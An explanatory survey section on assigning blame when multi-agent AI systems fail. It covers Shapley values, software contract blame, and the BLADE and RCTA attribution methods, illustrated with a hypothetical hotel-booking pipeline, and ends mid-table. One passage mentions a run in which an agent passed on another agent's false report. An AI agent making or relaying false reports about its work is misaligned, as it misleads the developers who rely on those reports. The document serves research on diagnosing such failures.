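*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies agents that take many actions in sequence. It divides blame for a loss in average performance rather than for a single failure. The loss is the difference between the average result of the agents' actual policies (the rules by which they choose actions) and the best result the team could have achieved. For any group of agents, the paper also calculates how much of the loss the group could have avoided by changing its own policies while the other agents kept theirs.

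This can divide the blame between the same two agents very differently. Suppose the planner gets the number of nights wrong in 10% of runs, the booking agent gets the name wrong in 20%, and the mistakes are independent. Then 72% of bookings are right and the loss is 0.28. The planner's Shapley value is 0.09 and the booking agent's is 0.19. Over many runs the booking agent bears about two thirds of the blame, although replaying case E puts all of it on the planner and the Shapley value for that one run splits it equally. The average is the better guide for a developer deciding which agent to improve, but a user with one cancelled booking will care about the single run.

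Triantafyllou and colleagues list properties that a fair method should have and compare five methods, including the Shapley value. Marginal contribution blames each agent for what could have been gained if it alone had acted differently. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as it can without blaming any group for more than that group could have avoided. The fifth, average participation, is their own proposal. For every possible group, it splits what the group could have avoided equally among the members that affect the outcome, then averages the results. "Partly" in the table means the method has a weaker version of the property.

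| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity: total blame never exceeds the loss | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency: total blame equals the loss | No | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Rationality: no group gets more blame than it could have avoided | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry: agents with equal effects get equal blame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
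| Invariance: an agent whose change never helps gets no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity: blame depends only on an agent's contributions and rises with them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for improving the result | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |

Marginal contribution, like the test for a decisive error, holds everything else fixed, and it fails in the same way. It assigns no blame in case E, and where any of three agents could have saved the booking, it assigns each of them blame for the whole loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues found both effects in a simulation with four agents that all choose the wrong move. Marginal contribution assigned more total blame than there was loss when one better choice would have been enough, and no blame when success needed two.

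The Banzhaf index can also assign shares of blame that add up to more than 1. In the booking that needed a countersignature, it gives the planner 3/4 and the other two 1/4 each, a total of 5/4.

Performance monotonicity matters most for training, and the Shapley value lacks it. Suppose the planner's message is right only half the time, and the booking agent has only two options. It can obey the message, which makes half the bookings right, or ignore it and always book three nights, which suits 60% of users. Suppose also that a perfect planner with an obedient agent would get every booking right. The agent's blame under the Shapley value is 0.05 if it obeys and 0.20 if it ignores the planner, even though ignoring the planner improves the result by ten percentage points.

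The higher figure makes some sense, because an agent that ignores its instructions makes any improvement in the planner worthless. But a developer who used these values as penalties would teach the agent to follow a planner that is wrong half the time. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method, the Shapley value included, can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Anyone who wants performance monotonicity, which ensures that agents never lose by improving the result, therefore has to give up one of the other three.

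Average participation is designed to give up part of efficiency, the requirement that the agents' shares add up to the whole loss. In case E, it assigns 1/6 to each agent and leaves two thirds of the loss unassigned. A test of the incentive used a grid with dangerous cells, where one agent steered and a second could override it for a penalty. The second agent relied on a model of how the first behaved. It received the least blame when that model was accurate under average participation and marginal contribution, but not under the Shapley value or the Banzhaf index.

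### What if nobody knows the error rates?

All these methods require knowing how the agents behave, but an investigator usually has only a sample of their behavior. If the booking agent gets the name wrong in 2 of 10 replays, its true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 56%. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that putting a single best estimate into the Shapley formula typically gave an agent too much blame, and that the excess grew with the uncertainty.

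Their remedy is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. For each agent separately, the investigator uses whichever plausible policy gives that agent the least blame. No agent then gets more blame than it would if the policies were known.

This leaves much of the loss unassigned. In the long-run Lyon example, suppose the planner's error rate is known to be 10% and the booking agent's is between 3% and 56%. The booking agent's blame is about 0.03 in the case most favourable to it, and the planner's is about 0.07 in the case most favourable to it. These add up to 0.10, but the best estimate of the loss was 0.28. The planner also now receives more blame than the booking agent, reversing their order. In the experiments, average participation stayed closest to its correct values under uncertainty, while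 marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality soon assigned no blame at all.

More replays would narrow the range, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of suspect steps. Ten suspect steps form 1,024 possible groups, and replaying each group 20 times would take more than 20,000 runs. Alechina and colleagues show that degrees of responsibility are easy to compute for plans in which only one set of earlier steps can prepare each later one, but hard in general when several sets could.

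Methods for language-model agents have mostly avoided the full calculation. According to Liao and colleagues, FAMAS (Ge and colleagues, 2025) estimates the responsibility of steps by running a task repeatedly, which takes considerable computation. This is at least closer to dividing blame than naming one culprit is. Error-Chain-Aware Optimization assigns equal shares and needs no replays.

*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) falls between these and the older theory. It assigns responsibility for specific events in a single run, which the 2021 work on averages did not do, and its model suits agents that must decide under uncertainty.

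### Objections to dividing the blame

A fair criticism is that the shares depend on what the investigator counts as correct behaviour. In case E, the corrected message was "three nights". But suppose a good planner would also have copied the guest's name into the message, and the booking agent would have used it. Correcting the planner alone would then save the booking, and the planner's Shapley value would rise from 1/2 to 1, even though the log is the same.

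Every judgement of fault needs a standard, and a numerical method at least requires the investigator to state it. The developer should write down each agent's duties before the run and use the same standard for every failure. If the planner's role doesn't include copying names, the blame in case E is split equally. Setting the standard in advance stops an investigator from choosing one to suit the verdict, though it doesn't make the numbers objective.

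Each side's share also depends on whether the investigator counts decisions or agents. Error-Chain-Aware Optimization counts decisions, so an agent that errs twice bears two shares. Counting agents seems better for dividing a fee, since a second mistake in a booking that is already wrong does no extra harm. But if the booking agent had entered both the wrong name and the wrong arrival date, a developer who split it into two agents, one for each task, would raise that side's share from half to two thirds.

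Another objection is that equal shares ignore duty. When the planner, the booking agent and the checker could each have saved the booking, the Shapley value gives each a third of the blame, even if only the checker was supposed to compare the booking with the request. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is based only on the outcomes of the agents' behaviour, and that one could instead judge the behaviour against a set of rules.

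Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting contributions when some should count for more. A mistake's responsibility is then its weight divided by the sum of that weight and the weights of the other things that would have to change. If the planner's duty in case E has weight 3 and the agent's has weight 1, their shares are 3/4 and 1/4.

Weights make no difference, however, when each agent alone could have prevented the failure, because nothing else then has to change and every agent's responsibility stays at 1. Chockler and Halpern seem to overlook this in their example, in which one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and the porch, which can hold 999, collapses. They give each person responsibility 1/2 and offer weights to separate the two. But removing either load would have saved the porch, so by their definition both people have responsibility 1, with or without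 weights.

A simpler answer is to decide first which agents breached a duty, then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among them. The investigator leaves out any agent that breached no duty and treats its behaviour as part of the background. If the booking agent had no duty to question the number of nights, the planner and the checker each get half the blame.

Some philosophers doubt that group blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Cooper, who in 1968 compared group blame to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount supplied by each. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that individual shares add up to the whole.

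In Case E, each agent made a mistake that we can describe without mentioning the other, so the comparison with the stew doesn't fit. It fits better when two agents use the same word in different but sensible ways. If the planner writes "arrive Friday night" for a flight that lands at 1 a.m. on Saturday, and the booking agent reserves the room from Saturday afternoon, neither has clearly done anything wrong. The developer can still attribute the loss to the lack of a convention about dates, and give the agents one.

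## What can be learned from how software contracts blame the caller or the called function?

Programmers write software contracts that require the code calling a function to supply suitable input (the precondition) and the function to then return a suitable result (the postcondition). If a check fails while the program is running, the system stops and identifies which party broke the contract. According to *Behavioral Software Contracts* (Findler, 2002), the parties must also agree on how to monitor the contract and how to assign blame.

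*Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) gives the example of a function f that accepts whole numbers greater than 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. If the caller passes 4, the caller is to blame. If the caller passes 12 and f returns 150, f is to blame.

In a handoff, the sender is the caller and the recipient is the called function. Suppose a contract for the Lyon booking has a precondition that the planner's message states the city, the number of nights and a limit on the total price, and a postcondition that the booking matches all three. In case D, the message has no price limit. This breaks the precondition, so the planner is to blame, and the system stops before anyone spends €600. In case B, the €480 bill breaks the postcondition, so the booking agent is to blame.

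Case A passes the contract, because "two nights" is a valid number of nights and the agent books two. Catching the mistake requires a second contract, between the user and the planner, in which the planner is the called function and its message must match the user's request. Case C also passes the original contract, which doesn't mention the guest's name. Most contracts check only part of what a function does. Findler and Felleisen's first contract for a square-root function requires only that the input and the result not be negative, so it would accept 7 as the square root of 9. Their stricter version also requires the square of the result to be within 0.01 of the input.

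Under these contracts, a function is never blamed for failing to correct bad input, even if it could easily have done so. This is reasonable in software, where the program stops at the failed check, but an agent can guess what is missing and carry on.

### When one function hands over another

Blame gets harder to assign when the input to a function is itself a function. Findler and Felleisen describe a function g that receives another function, f, and may call it. The contract for g is

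(greater than 9 → 0 to 99) → 0 to 99

An arrow separates a function's input from its output. The part in brackets covers f, and the last part covers g's result.

The system cannot check f when g receives it, because no program can work out in general whether a function will always return numbers from 0 to 99. It has to wait until something calls f and check that call. If g calls f with 0, which is a bad input, g is to blame because it is the caller, and bad inputs are normally the caller's fault. If g correctly calls f with 10 and f returns −10, the code that gave f to g is to blame.

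Findler and Felleisen assign responsibility for each condition in a contract by counting the arrows that have the condition on their left. If the count is even, the function with the contract is responsible, and if it is odd, the caller is.

| Condition | Arrows it stands to the left of | Who must ensure it |
|---|---|---|
| The number given to f is greater than 9 | 2 | g |
| f returns a number from 0 to 99 | 1 | The caller of g |
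| g returns a number from 0 to 99 | 0 | g |

The count follows from the rule that whoever supplied the bad value is to blame. The same rule applies when a planner gives the booking agent another agent to use, such as a currency converter. If the booking agent sends the converter an amount in pounds labelled as dollars, the booking agent is at fault. If the converter returns nonsense for a correct request, the planner is at fault for supplying it, and can then invoke its own contract with the converter.

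Because the system must wait for a call to check a function, it may detect a violation long after the handover. DrScheme, a programming environment, lets extensions register functions that add panels to its preferences window. Each new panel must be the first in the window, but the system can only check this when a user opens the window and the functions run. Findler and Felleisen therefore require the checker to report both where the parties established the contract and where it found the violation. Someone investigating a handoff between AI agents likewise needs to know where the agents' obligations were set and where the violation was found.

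### Why "well-typed programs can't be blamed"

A type declares what kind of value a piece of code accepts or returns, such as a whole number. In typed code, a program checks these declarations before the code runs. Many systems mix typed code with untyped code, which gets no such check, so they need run-time checks where the two meet.

*Well-typed programs can't be blamed* (Wadler and Findler, 2009) proves that when a run-time check fails at the boundary between more precisely typed code and less precisely typed code, the less precisely typed side is always to blame. For example, if typed code expects a function that turns one whole number into another, but receives an untyped function that returns "true", the untyped function is to blame. If untyped code passes "true" to a typed function that adds 1 to a number, the untyped caller is to blame.

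The theorem also covers degrees of precision. "A whole number that isn't negative" is a more precise type than "a whole number". In one of Wadler and Findler's examples, a function that subtracts 2 has the less precise type, but the surrounding code relies on the more precise one. When given 1, the function returns −1 and is blamed.

Wadler (2015) concedes in *A complement to blame* that the result may seem obvious. He argues that it was still worth proving because formal proofs help people design sound languages, but reports that few others share his enthusiasm for it.

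Typed code escapes blame under the theorem because a checker has already approved it. Precise wording alone doesn't give an agent's instruction the same protection, so the theorem doesn't justify always blaming the vaguer side. The instruction "Book two nights" is precise but wrong. The theorem also covers only type errors. A typed function that adds 2 when it should add 1 returns a wrong number without breaking any type.

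The declared types can be wrong too. In *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types*, Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2023) studied mistakes that programmers make when they add types to existing libraries. Run-time checks alone were typically less helpful than the safety checks already built into the underlying language. Natural, one kind of run-time check, gave significantly better debugging hints when combined with blame.

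### When the contract itself is wrong

A contract is also code, so it can contain errors. *Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) shows how these errors can lead a monitor, the program that enforces a contract, to blame an innocent party.

In the first example, a server function receives a function f from its client and calls it with 42. The contract says f must only receive positive numbers. But it also sets a condition on the server's result, and tests that condition by running f with 0. Since 0 isn't positive, this check violates the contract, even though neither the server nor the client did anything wrong. The second example adds a layer of functions, and there the client makes the harmless call with 42.

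Dimoulas and colleagues compare three monitors on these programs.

| Monitor | How it treats the contract's own code | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | Trusts it | No error | No error |
| Picky | Checks it, but can blame only the server or the client | Blames the server | Blames the client |
| Indy | Checks it, and can blame the contract | Blames the contract | Blames the contract |

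"Correct Blame for Contracts" holds that a monitor may blame a party only if that party controlled the value that failed the check. It proves that the lax and indy monitors meet this criterion and that the picky one doesn't. The lax monitor avoids false accusations partly because it misses some violations. The indy monitor treats the contract as a party of its own and still reports an error whenever the picky one does.

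Someone still has to repair a faulty contract. In Racket, the programming language that DrScheme was built for, a contract can be part of a module's export interface. Racket then treats the contract as part of that module and blames the module if the contract is faulty. When typed code imports something from an untyped module and adds its own contract, the contract belongs to the typed code. In both cases, the party that wrote the contract is responsible for its faults, which seems a sensible rule for handoffs between AI agents too.

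Suppose a developer gives the Lyon agents a shared form with a field for the maximum price of the whole stay, and an automatic check on each booking. The planner enters €450 and the booking agent books a room for €420 for the whole stay. The check treats €420 as the price of one night, multiplies it by three, and rejects the booking at €1,260. Both agents supplied correct values and the check produced the wrong figure, so the specification is to blame and the developer has to correct it. A monitor that could blame only the planner or the booking agent would probably blame the booking agent, because its booking failed the check. *LongRCA Bench* allows for faulty specifications only when a task and its official test explicitly conflict.

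Making the contract a party doesn't help if a specification is consistent but wrong. If the specification omits the guest's name, as in case C, the monitor reports no error and assigns no blame.

### Does following the blame lead to the bug?

The function that controls a bad value may not have caused it. It can receive a wrong number, pass it on, and be blamed because its contract was the first one strict enough to detect the problem. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programmers can still use blame to find the bug.

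Lazarek and colleagues begin with a program that lists prime numbers. It has three parts: "sift" removes the multiples of a number from a list, "sieve" applies sift repeatedly, and "primes" holds the result. They plant a bug in sift that makes the second number in the list 4, and the system blames primes, whose contract required prime numbers. A programmer who looks at primes will find nothing wrong, so the programmer writes a stricter contract for sieve, which supplies the values in primes, and runs the program again. The system now blames sieve. After the programmer tightens the contract for sift as well, the system blames sift, where the bug is.

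Lazarek and colleagues took seven Racket programs with 10 to 59 components each and wrote contracts for every component at three levels of strictness. The loosest contracts checked nothing, the middle ones checked types, and the strictest described the correct behaviour as fully as was practical. They then planted one small bug at a time, such as a minus in place of a plus. A separate program started from random mixtures of strict and loose contracts and repeatedly tightened the contract of whichever component was blamed, until it could go no further.

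They followed 43,745 of these trails in 228 faulty versions of the programs. All but 276 ended at the component with the bug. Those 276 were all in Dungeon, a program that draws maps for a game, and made up 7% of its trails.

Those failures all happened because several components drew numbers from one shared sequence, and the program worked only if each took the right amount. In a simplified version, the sequence is 1, 2, 3, 30. The first function should take two numbers and the second should take one, and each number they take must be no more than 10. A bug makes the first function take three, so the second receives 30 and gets the blame. Racket's standard tools cannot express a contract that blames the first function instead.

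Agents that share a budget could fail in the same way. If the agent that books trains buys one ticket too many, the hotel agent may have only €300 left and spend more than that. A contract that covers only the hotel booking would blame the hotel agent.

Lazarek and colleagues also checked whether each step of a trail moved the blame closer to the bug. In three trails, all in one program, at least one step did not. They traced these apparent exceptions to a quirk in how they measured distance, and the blame still reached the right component.

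This is good evidence that blame can guide a search even when it first falls on the wrong component. But the conditions were favourable, because each program had exactly one bug and the experiment left out bugs that even the strictest contracts couldn't detect. The contracts were also meant to be correct, and Lazarek and colleagues point out that blame means little if they aren't. With agents, the same agent may make a different mistake on the next run, so a developer who tightens a check and sees the blame shift can't be sure that the check caused it.

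### Auditing how agents use information

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) applies the idea to the logs of failed multi-agent runs. In its opening example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeats the mistake. Tracing the information to its source would lead back through the misreading to the program's output, which was correct, so an investigator also has to compare what each step received with how it used it.

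BLADE treats every use of an earlier step by a later one as a possible contract. This is broader than a handoff between two agents, since the earlier step may be a search result or a tool's output. All the judgements come from Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability. The method has three stages:

1. **Rebuild the dependencies.** For each step, Jev picks the earlier step that it mainly relies on. Jev also picks any earlier step that it repeats, contradicts or repairs. BLADE keeps the links with a probability of at least 0.3.
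2. **Audit selected links.** For each step, BLADE takes at most the two likeliest sources and asks how the step used them, given the requirements in the user's task. Jev chooses one of nine labels.
3. **Judge the whole run.** Jev reads the full log together with the links and the audit findings, and picks the first decisive error. Every step remains a candidate, including those with no finding against them.

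The table lists the nine labels. The examples from the Lyon booking are this reference's own.

| Group | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Faithful use | The planner writes "three nights" and the agent books three |
| Kept | Unrelated | The agent doesn't use the planner's note about restaurants |
| Kept | Unknown | The log doesn't show how the agent used a listing |
| Breach | Unverified adoption | A guess of "about €140" becomes the confirmed price |
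| Breach | Inapplicable use | The agent relies on last year's prices |
| Breach | Misinterpretation | The agent reads "€160 a night" as the price of the whole stay |
| Breach | Correction with new error | The planner writes "two nights"; the agent notices the mistake but books four |
| Inherited or repaired | Propagation | The planner writes "two nights" and the agent books two |
| Inherited or repaired | Correction | The planner writes "two nights"; the agent reads the request and books three |

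These labels match the distinction between inherited and new errors fairly well, but they leave gaps. The propagation label covers both agents that could have noticed the mistake and agents that couldn't, so the audit doesn't identify missed corrections. An agent that invents a guest's name may have used no source, which leaves no link to audit. This is one reason to let the final judgement overrule the findings, and another is that a later step may have repaired a real breach. Jev's prompt for the last stage includes a warning that the links and findings may be wrong and an instruction to check them against the log.

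BLADE also blames whichever agent the log lists as having written the chosen step. In the software-repair run where the terminal relayed another agent's false report, BLADE would blame the terminal if it chose the annotated step.

Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,228 failed runs from five benchmark subsets. The table gives exact-step accuracy in percent. "Whole log at once" means Jev answered the same final question without any links or findings. In the injected subsets, researchers inserted an error into the run, while natural failures happened without interference.

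| Subset | Failures | Whole log at once | Dependencies only | Dependencies and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-crafted | Natural | 24.1 | 27.6 | 31.0 |
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Natural | 50.0 | 51.6 | 54.0 |
| Who&When Pro, Magentic-One | Injected | 78.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 |
| Who&When Pro, DyLAN | Injected | 52.6 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| Who&When Pro, MetaGPT | Injected | 54.3 | Not reported | 65.4 |

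BLADE was on average 5.6 percentage points more accurate than reading the whole log at once, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 8.6. Knowing the dependencies raised accuracy slightly on three subsets and lowered it slightly on the injected Magentic-One runs. Adding the audits raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four subsets where Guo and colleagues tested this. Accuracy fell when they attached the same links and findings to the wrong pairs of steps, so the audits seem to contain information about where errors begin.

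On three subsets, BLADE did at least as well as a version that audited every pair of steps, with only 13% to 23% as many audits. BLADE cost an estimated $1.90 for all 1,228 runs.

On the injected Magentic-One runs, the final judge scored the same 80.9% when it saw only the breaches, without the labels for inherited errors and repairs. Separating inherited errors from new ones may still have helped by preventing steps that only passed on an error from being listed as breaches.

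The gap between 80.9% on injected errors and 31.0% on natural ones matters more than the gain from auditing. Both figures come from Magentic-One runs, so a difference in multi-agent systems can't explain the gap. BLADE can't explain it either, because accuracy was already 78.7% on injected errors and 24.1% on natural ones when the whole log was read at once. Run length is probably part of the reason. Among the injected runs, BLADE's accuracy was 78.8% for those with four to seven agent steps and 56.1% for longer ones. An injected error also tends to stand out in a run that was otherwise going well, whereas a natural failure may contain several doubtful steps.

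The audit findings support this explanation. In the injected Magentic-One runs, 59.5% of the decisions that BLADE flagged as breaches were the decisive step, compared with only 11.9% in the natural failures in Who&When. A breach in a natural failure is weak evidence that the decision was decisive, but still useful, since only 5.2% of the decisions without a finding were decisive.

The hand-crafted subset is also small, with 58 runs, and BLADE's lead over reading the whole log at once is four runs. A simple binary search, which repeatedly halves the suspect part of the log, matched BLADE's 31.0% without any audits.

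### Where the comparison with software fails

A software contract has an exact precondition that both sides can read before the call. A handoff in ordinary language rarely has one, as the missing price limit in case D showed. BLADE finds its requirements by splitting the user's task into list items, clauses or sentences. This works for "three nights" and "no more than €450", but less well for "somewhere central", which the planner and the booking agent might reasonably interpret differently. Neither agent has agreed to a definition, so an auditor who finds a breach is partly deciding afterwards what the handoff required.

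Racket and BLADE also provide different evidence. When Racket reports that the second prime number is 4, anyone can confirm that 4 isn't prime. BLADE reports the label that Jev rated most likely. Jev also chooses the links to audit and gives the final verdict, so one misreading of a passage could affect all three stages. Guo and colleagues have not yet tested the method with another model.

Jev also uses the complete log to audit a step, without the safeguard against hindsight that Diao and colleagues gave their judge. Its audit is therefore a poor guide to whether the recipient should have noticed the error.

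An ordinary program can check some details of a handoff, such as the number of nights, so those parts can have a real contract. Developers could use audits like BLADE's only for the rest, and treat the findings as leads to investigate.

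## How well can people and programs tell an inherited error from a new one?

Testing a program that assigns blame requires failed runs with known answers, and in most benchmarks those answers come from people who have read the logs. These readers often disagree. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues recruited 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science, and two or three of them independently annotated each of 294 runs. Annotating a run typically took 30 to 40 minutes. The students could navigate the log using a model's factual summary, which contained no judgement about the cause.

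The students' answers on those runs form 310 pairs. The two students named the same responsible role in 66.1% of pairs and the same root step in 40.3%. Of the 185 pairs that named different steps, only 31 named steps within five of each other.

When two students blamed the same role, they also chose the same step 59.0% of the time. When they blamed different roles, the steps they chose were a median of 42 apart, and only about one pair in six chose steps within five of each other. Most pairs who disagreed about the role had therefore picked separate events in the run, rather than a message and the action that immediately followed it.

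Practice may improve agreement. In a calibration round on 100 runs, the same students had agreed on the role in 53.7% of pairs and on the step in 24.7%. Both rounds used the same definition of a root step but different runs, so practice may not explain the whole improvement.

People agree much better on the coarser question of whether a failure came from an agent's mistake or a defect in the task. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who judged this on a software-engineering benchmark reached a kappa of 0.929. GPT-5.2 Codex came close to the human verdicts, with a kappa of 0.833, when it could run code and tests in a sandbox. Weaker models too often blamed the task for an agent's mistake. It seems fairly easy to tell that some agent was at fault, but much harder to tell which one and when.

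### When several answers are reasonable

In *LongRCA Bench*, two experts resolved the students' disagreements and left one answer for each run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements between its annotators. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 logs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read every log and decided whether each step had helped to cause the failure. For every step they marked, they explained what was wrong and what the agent should have done. They received no guidance on what a correct run would look like.

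All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked. Two marked 27.8%, and just one marked the remaining 56.1%. The researchers attribute the disagreement to different expectations about strategy. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first, while another accepts starting with code.

Case D, in which the planner left out the price limit and the booking agent spent €600, could easily split experts in the same way. An expert who expects planners to repeat every limit would mark the planner's message as the error, and one who expects booking agents to ask about money would mark the booking. A developer who read their written reasons would see that they agree about what happened but disagree about what each agent should have done.

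These percentages probably overstate how much experts disagree about the main cause. Experts could mark any number of steps, so one who marked steps more readily than the others would add many that nobody else had marked. Some of the steps marked by only one expert may also be mistakes. MP-Bench partly accounts for this by ranking steps by how many experts marked them.

The researchers ran each language model three times on a log, merged its answers into a ranking, and compared that with the experts' ranking. Their main measure gives most weight to the top of the ranking, and a perfect match scores 1. On the Magentic-One logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.37, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. On the shorter CaptainAgent logs, they scored 0.79 and 0.78, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. Mixing models helped more than repeating one, and GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B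 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, run once each, together scored 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs.

In and colleagues conclude that language models are capable enough, and that they did badly on earlier benchmarks because those benchmarks allowed only one right answer. I think this goes too far. A ranking earns credit for including a step that only one expert marked, which is easier than naming the one step a benchmark counts as correct, so the higher scores could come from an easier test.

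*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also labels a set of contributing steps instead of a single root. An agent's first unsuccessful attempt doesn't count as a contributing step, because trying things out is legitimate. When a failure could have come from either bad reasoning or an uninformative tool result, the annotators discussed it until they agreed. With a set, annotators don't have to choose between the planner and the booking agent, but if the set contains both, a developer can't tell from the label whether the booking agent inherited the error or made its own.

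### What does a "correct" label mean?

After experts had resolved disagreements over the labels in *LongRCA Bench*, a final check removed 60 of 1,200 runs because the blame remained ambiguous, the label was invalid or the evidence was too thin. Each remaining label is therefore a well-supported reading of the log under one set of rules. A program that names a different step may be wrong, or it may agree with one of the students whom the experts overruled.

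Zhang, Feng and colleagues checked whether the choice of label affects how attribution methods compare. For each of the 294 runs with several annotations, they picked one student's answer at random and scored six methods against it, then repeated this 10,000 times. Their own method, RCTA, was the most accurate at identifying the exact step every time. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 21.8% against the final labels and an average of 23.5% against the students' answers. The choice of label barely affects which method ranks first, but this doesn't show that either set of labels is right.

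It is fairer to compare a program's score with how often the students agreed with each other than with 100%. A student scored against a fellow student would have found the exact step about 40% of the time, so a program at 24% is well behind people, but not as far behind as a comparison with 100% suggests. A program could score above 40%, because labels that experts have reviewed may be more consistent than first answers.

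Annotators can also agree on a label that misses what happened. The Who&When labels, for example, name an agent even for the runs that a software crash cut short.

Labelling only the visible symptom is easier, but it reveals little about where the error began. Wang, Wen and colleagues gave their 95 failed runs an average of 2.9 MAST labels each and compared the labels with the origins they had found. The label for incorrect verification covered five kinds of origin. In some runs, the checker approved a fact that another agent had made up. In others, it repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs, or approved a solution to the wrong task because a handoff had garbled the request. Someone who saw only this label would blame the checker each time, even though the error had begun elsewhere.

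### Natural and injected failures

Most work on automatic attribution starts from Who&When. Its successor, *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), is far larger because its failures are artificial. The table compares the main benchmarks, but they divide runs into steps differently, so the run lengths are only roughly comparable.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Average steps | Origin of the failures | What the label names |
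|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 22.2 | Natural | One agent and one step |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Not reported | Natural | One agent and one step |
| MP-Bench | 289 | 33 for Magentic-One, 8 for CaptainAgent | Natural | Every step that any expert marked |
| *Who&When Pro* | 12,326 | 7.5 | Injected | One agent, one step and the kind of error |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | 156.3 | Natural | One role and one step |

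Liu, Xi and colleagues create artificial failures by replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and inserting an error there. They keep a run only if the error makes it fail, according to *ReCast* (2026), which uses their benchmark to train and test its own method. Because they insert the error themselves, they know where it entered. Human reviewers looked at only 100 of the runs.

Injecting an error into a run establishes where the error was placed, but not which agent should have caught it. For example, a researcher might take a run that successfully booked three nights in Lyon and change "three nights" to "two nights" in the planner's message. If the booking agent has the user's request and still books three nights, the run succeeds and the benchmark excludes it. If the agent books two nights and the checker approves, the benchmark keeps the run and labels the planner as the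 agent at fault.

Whenever a later agent in one of these runs could have seen and repaired the error, it missed a chance to correct it, and the label doesn't record that. The discarded runs would have been useful too, because they show how often recipients catch a sender's mistakes.

The mix of injected errors may also differ from the mix that occurs naturally. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes another dataset of injected errors, for which a language model judged whether each error suited the run it would be added to. This check slightly skewed the mix of failures. Injected errors can also be much easier to find, as BLADE's results showed.

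The failures in *LongRCA Bench* arose in ordinary work. The median run continues for 48 steps after the root step, and 28.4% of runs continue for more than 100. The benchmark is less varied than its size suggests, since 685 of the 1,140 runs are travel-planning tasks. Three models, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, produced all the runs, and stronger agents may well fail in other ways.

### How RCTA traces an error to an instruction

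RCTA, short for Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution, is the method that Zhang, Feng and colleagues built for these long logs. It needs no training and works through prompts to a language model, in four stages:

1. Gather candidates. The program cuts the log into segments of up to about 32,000 characters, with a few steps of overlap. A model summarises each segment and proposes suspect steps, and a further call combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run. The program then retrieves the original text of up to 80 candidates. It gives priority to steps where the trouble may have become visible, followed by possible roots, and usually puts errors that the agents seem to have repaired lower down.
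2. Attach instructions. If an executor or a checker took the candidate step, the program looks backwards for the nearest handoff addressed to that agent. For other roles, it takes the nearest earlier handoff to anyone. If the log contains no handoff, it adds nothing.
3. Compare the instruction with the execution. The model reads the candidates and instructions alongside the task and decides whether the decisive error was already in an instruction or entered during execution. It then names a role and a root step separately.
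4. Validate. The program checks that the role and the step exist in the log and that any quoted instruction really appears there. If a check fails, the model gets one more try.

In case A, the candidates would probably include the two-night booking. RCTA would attach the planner's message, and the model would find "two nights" in it. The model could then name the message as the root, even if it was not an original candidate. In case B, the attached message would contain the correct limit of €450, so the €480 bill would have to be the booking agent's own error.

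The stage that attaches instructions attaches only the nearest message. If the planner had written "two nights" in one message and "please hurry" in the next, RCTA would attach "please hurry" to the booking. The model could then find the real source only if the earlier message was already a candidate or was attached to another step. The validation stage can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that the quoted instruction contains the error.

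Two runs of 162 steps each show RCTA at its best. In the software-repair run with the unconnected parser, the acting agent inherited the error from its instructions. In the other run, which had no marked handoff, an accommodation agent made a new error when it couldn't find suitable listings and proposed using estimated average prices instead. RCTA found the exact step in both runs with each of four language models, while none of the five rival methods found either step with any of those models.

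### Scores by method and model

Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared RCTA with three simple ways of reading a log and two more elaborate methods, ECHO and FALAT. ECHO (not the training method of the same name) combines several model-generated analyses. FALAT follows dependencies among decisions, messages and tool results.

The table gives exact-step accuracy in percent. The smaller sample has 40 runs from each of the benchmark's five sources, so travel planning counts for less in it.

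| Method | All 1,140 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 200 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 200 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 runs, Kimi K3 | 200 runs, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
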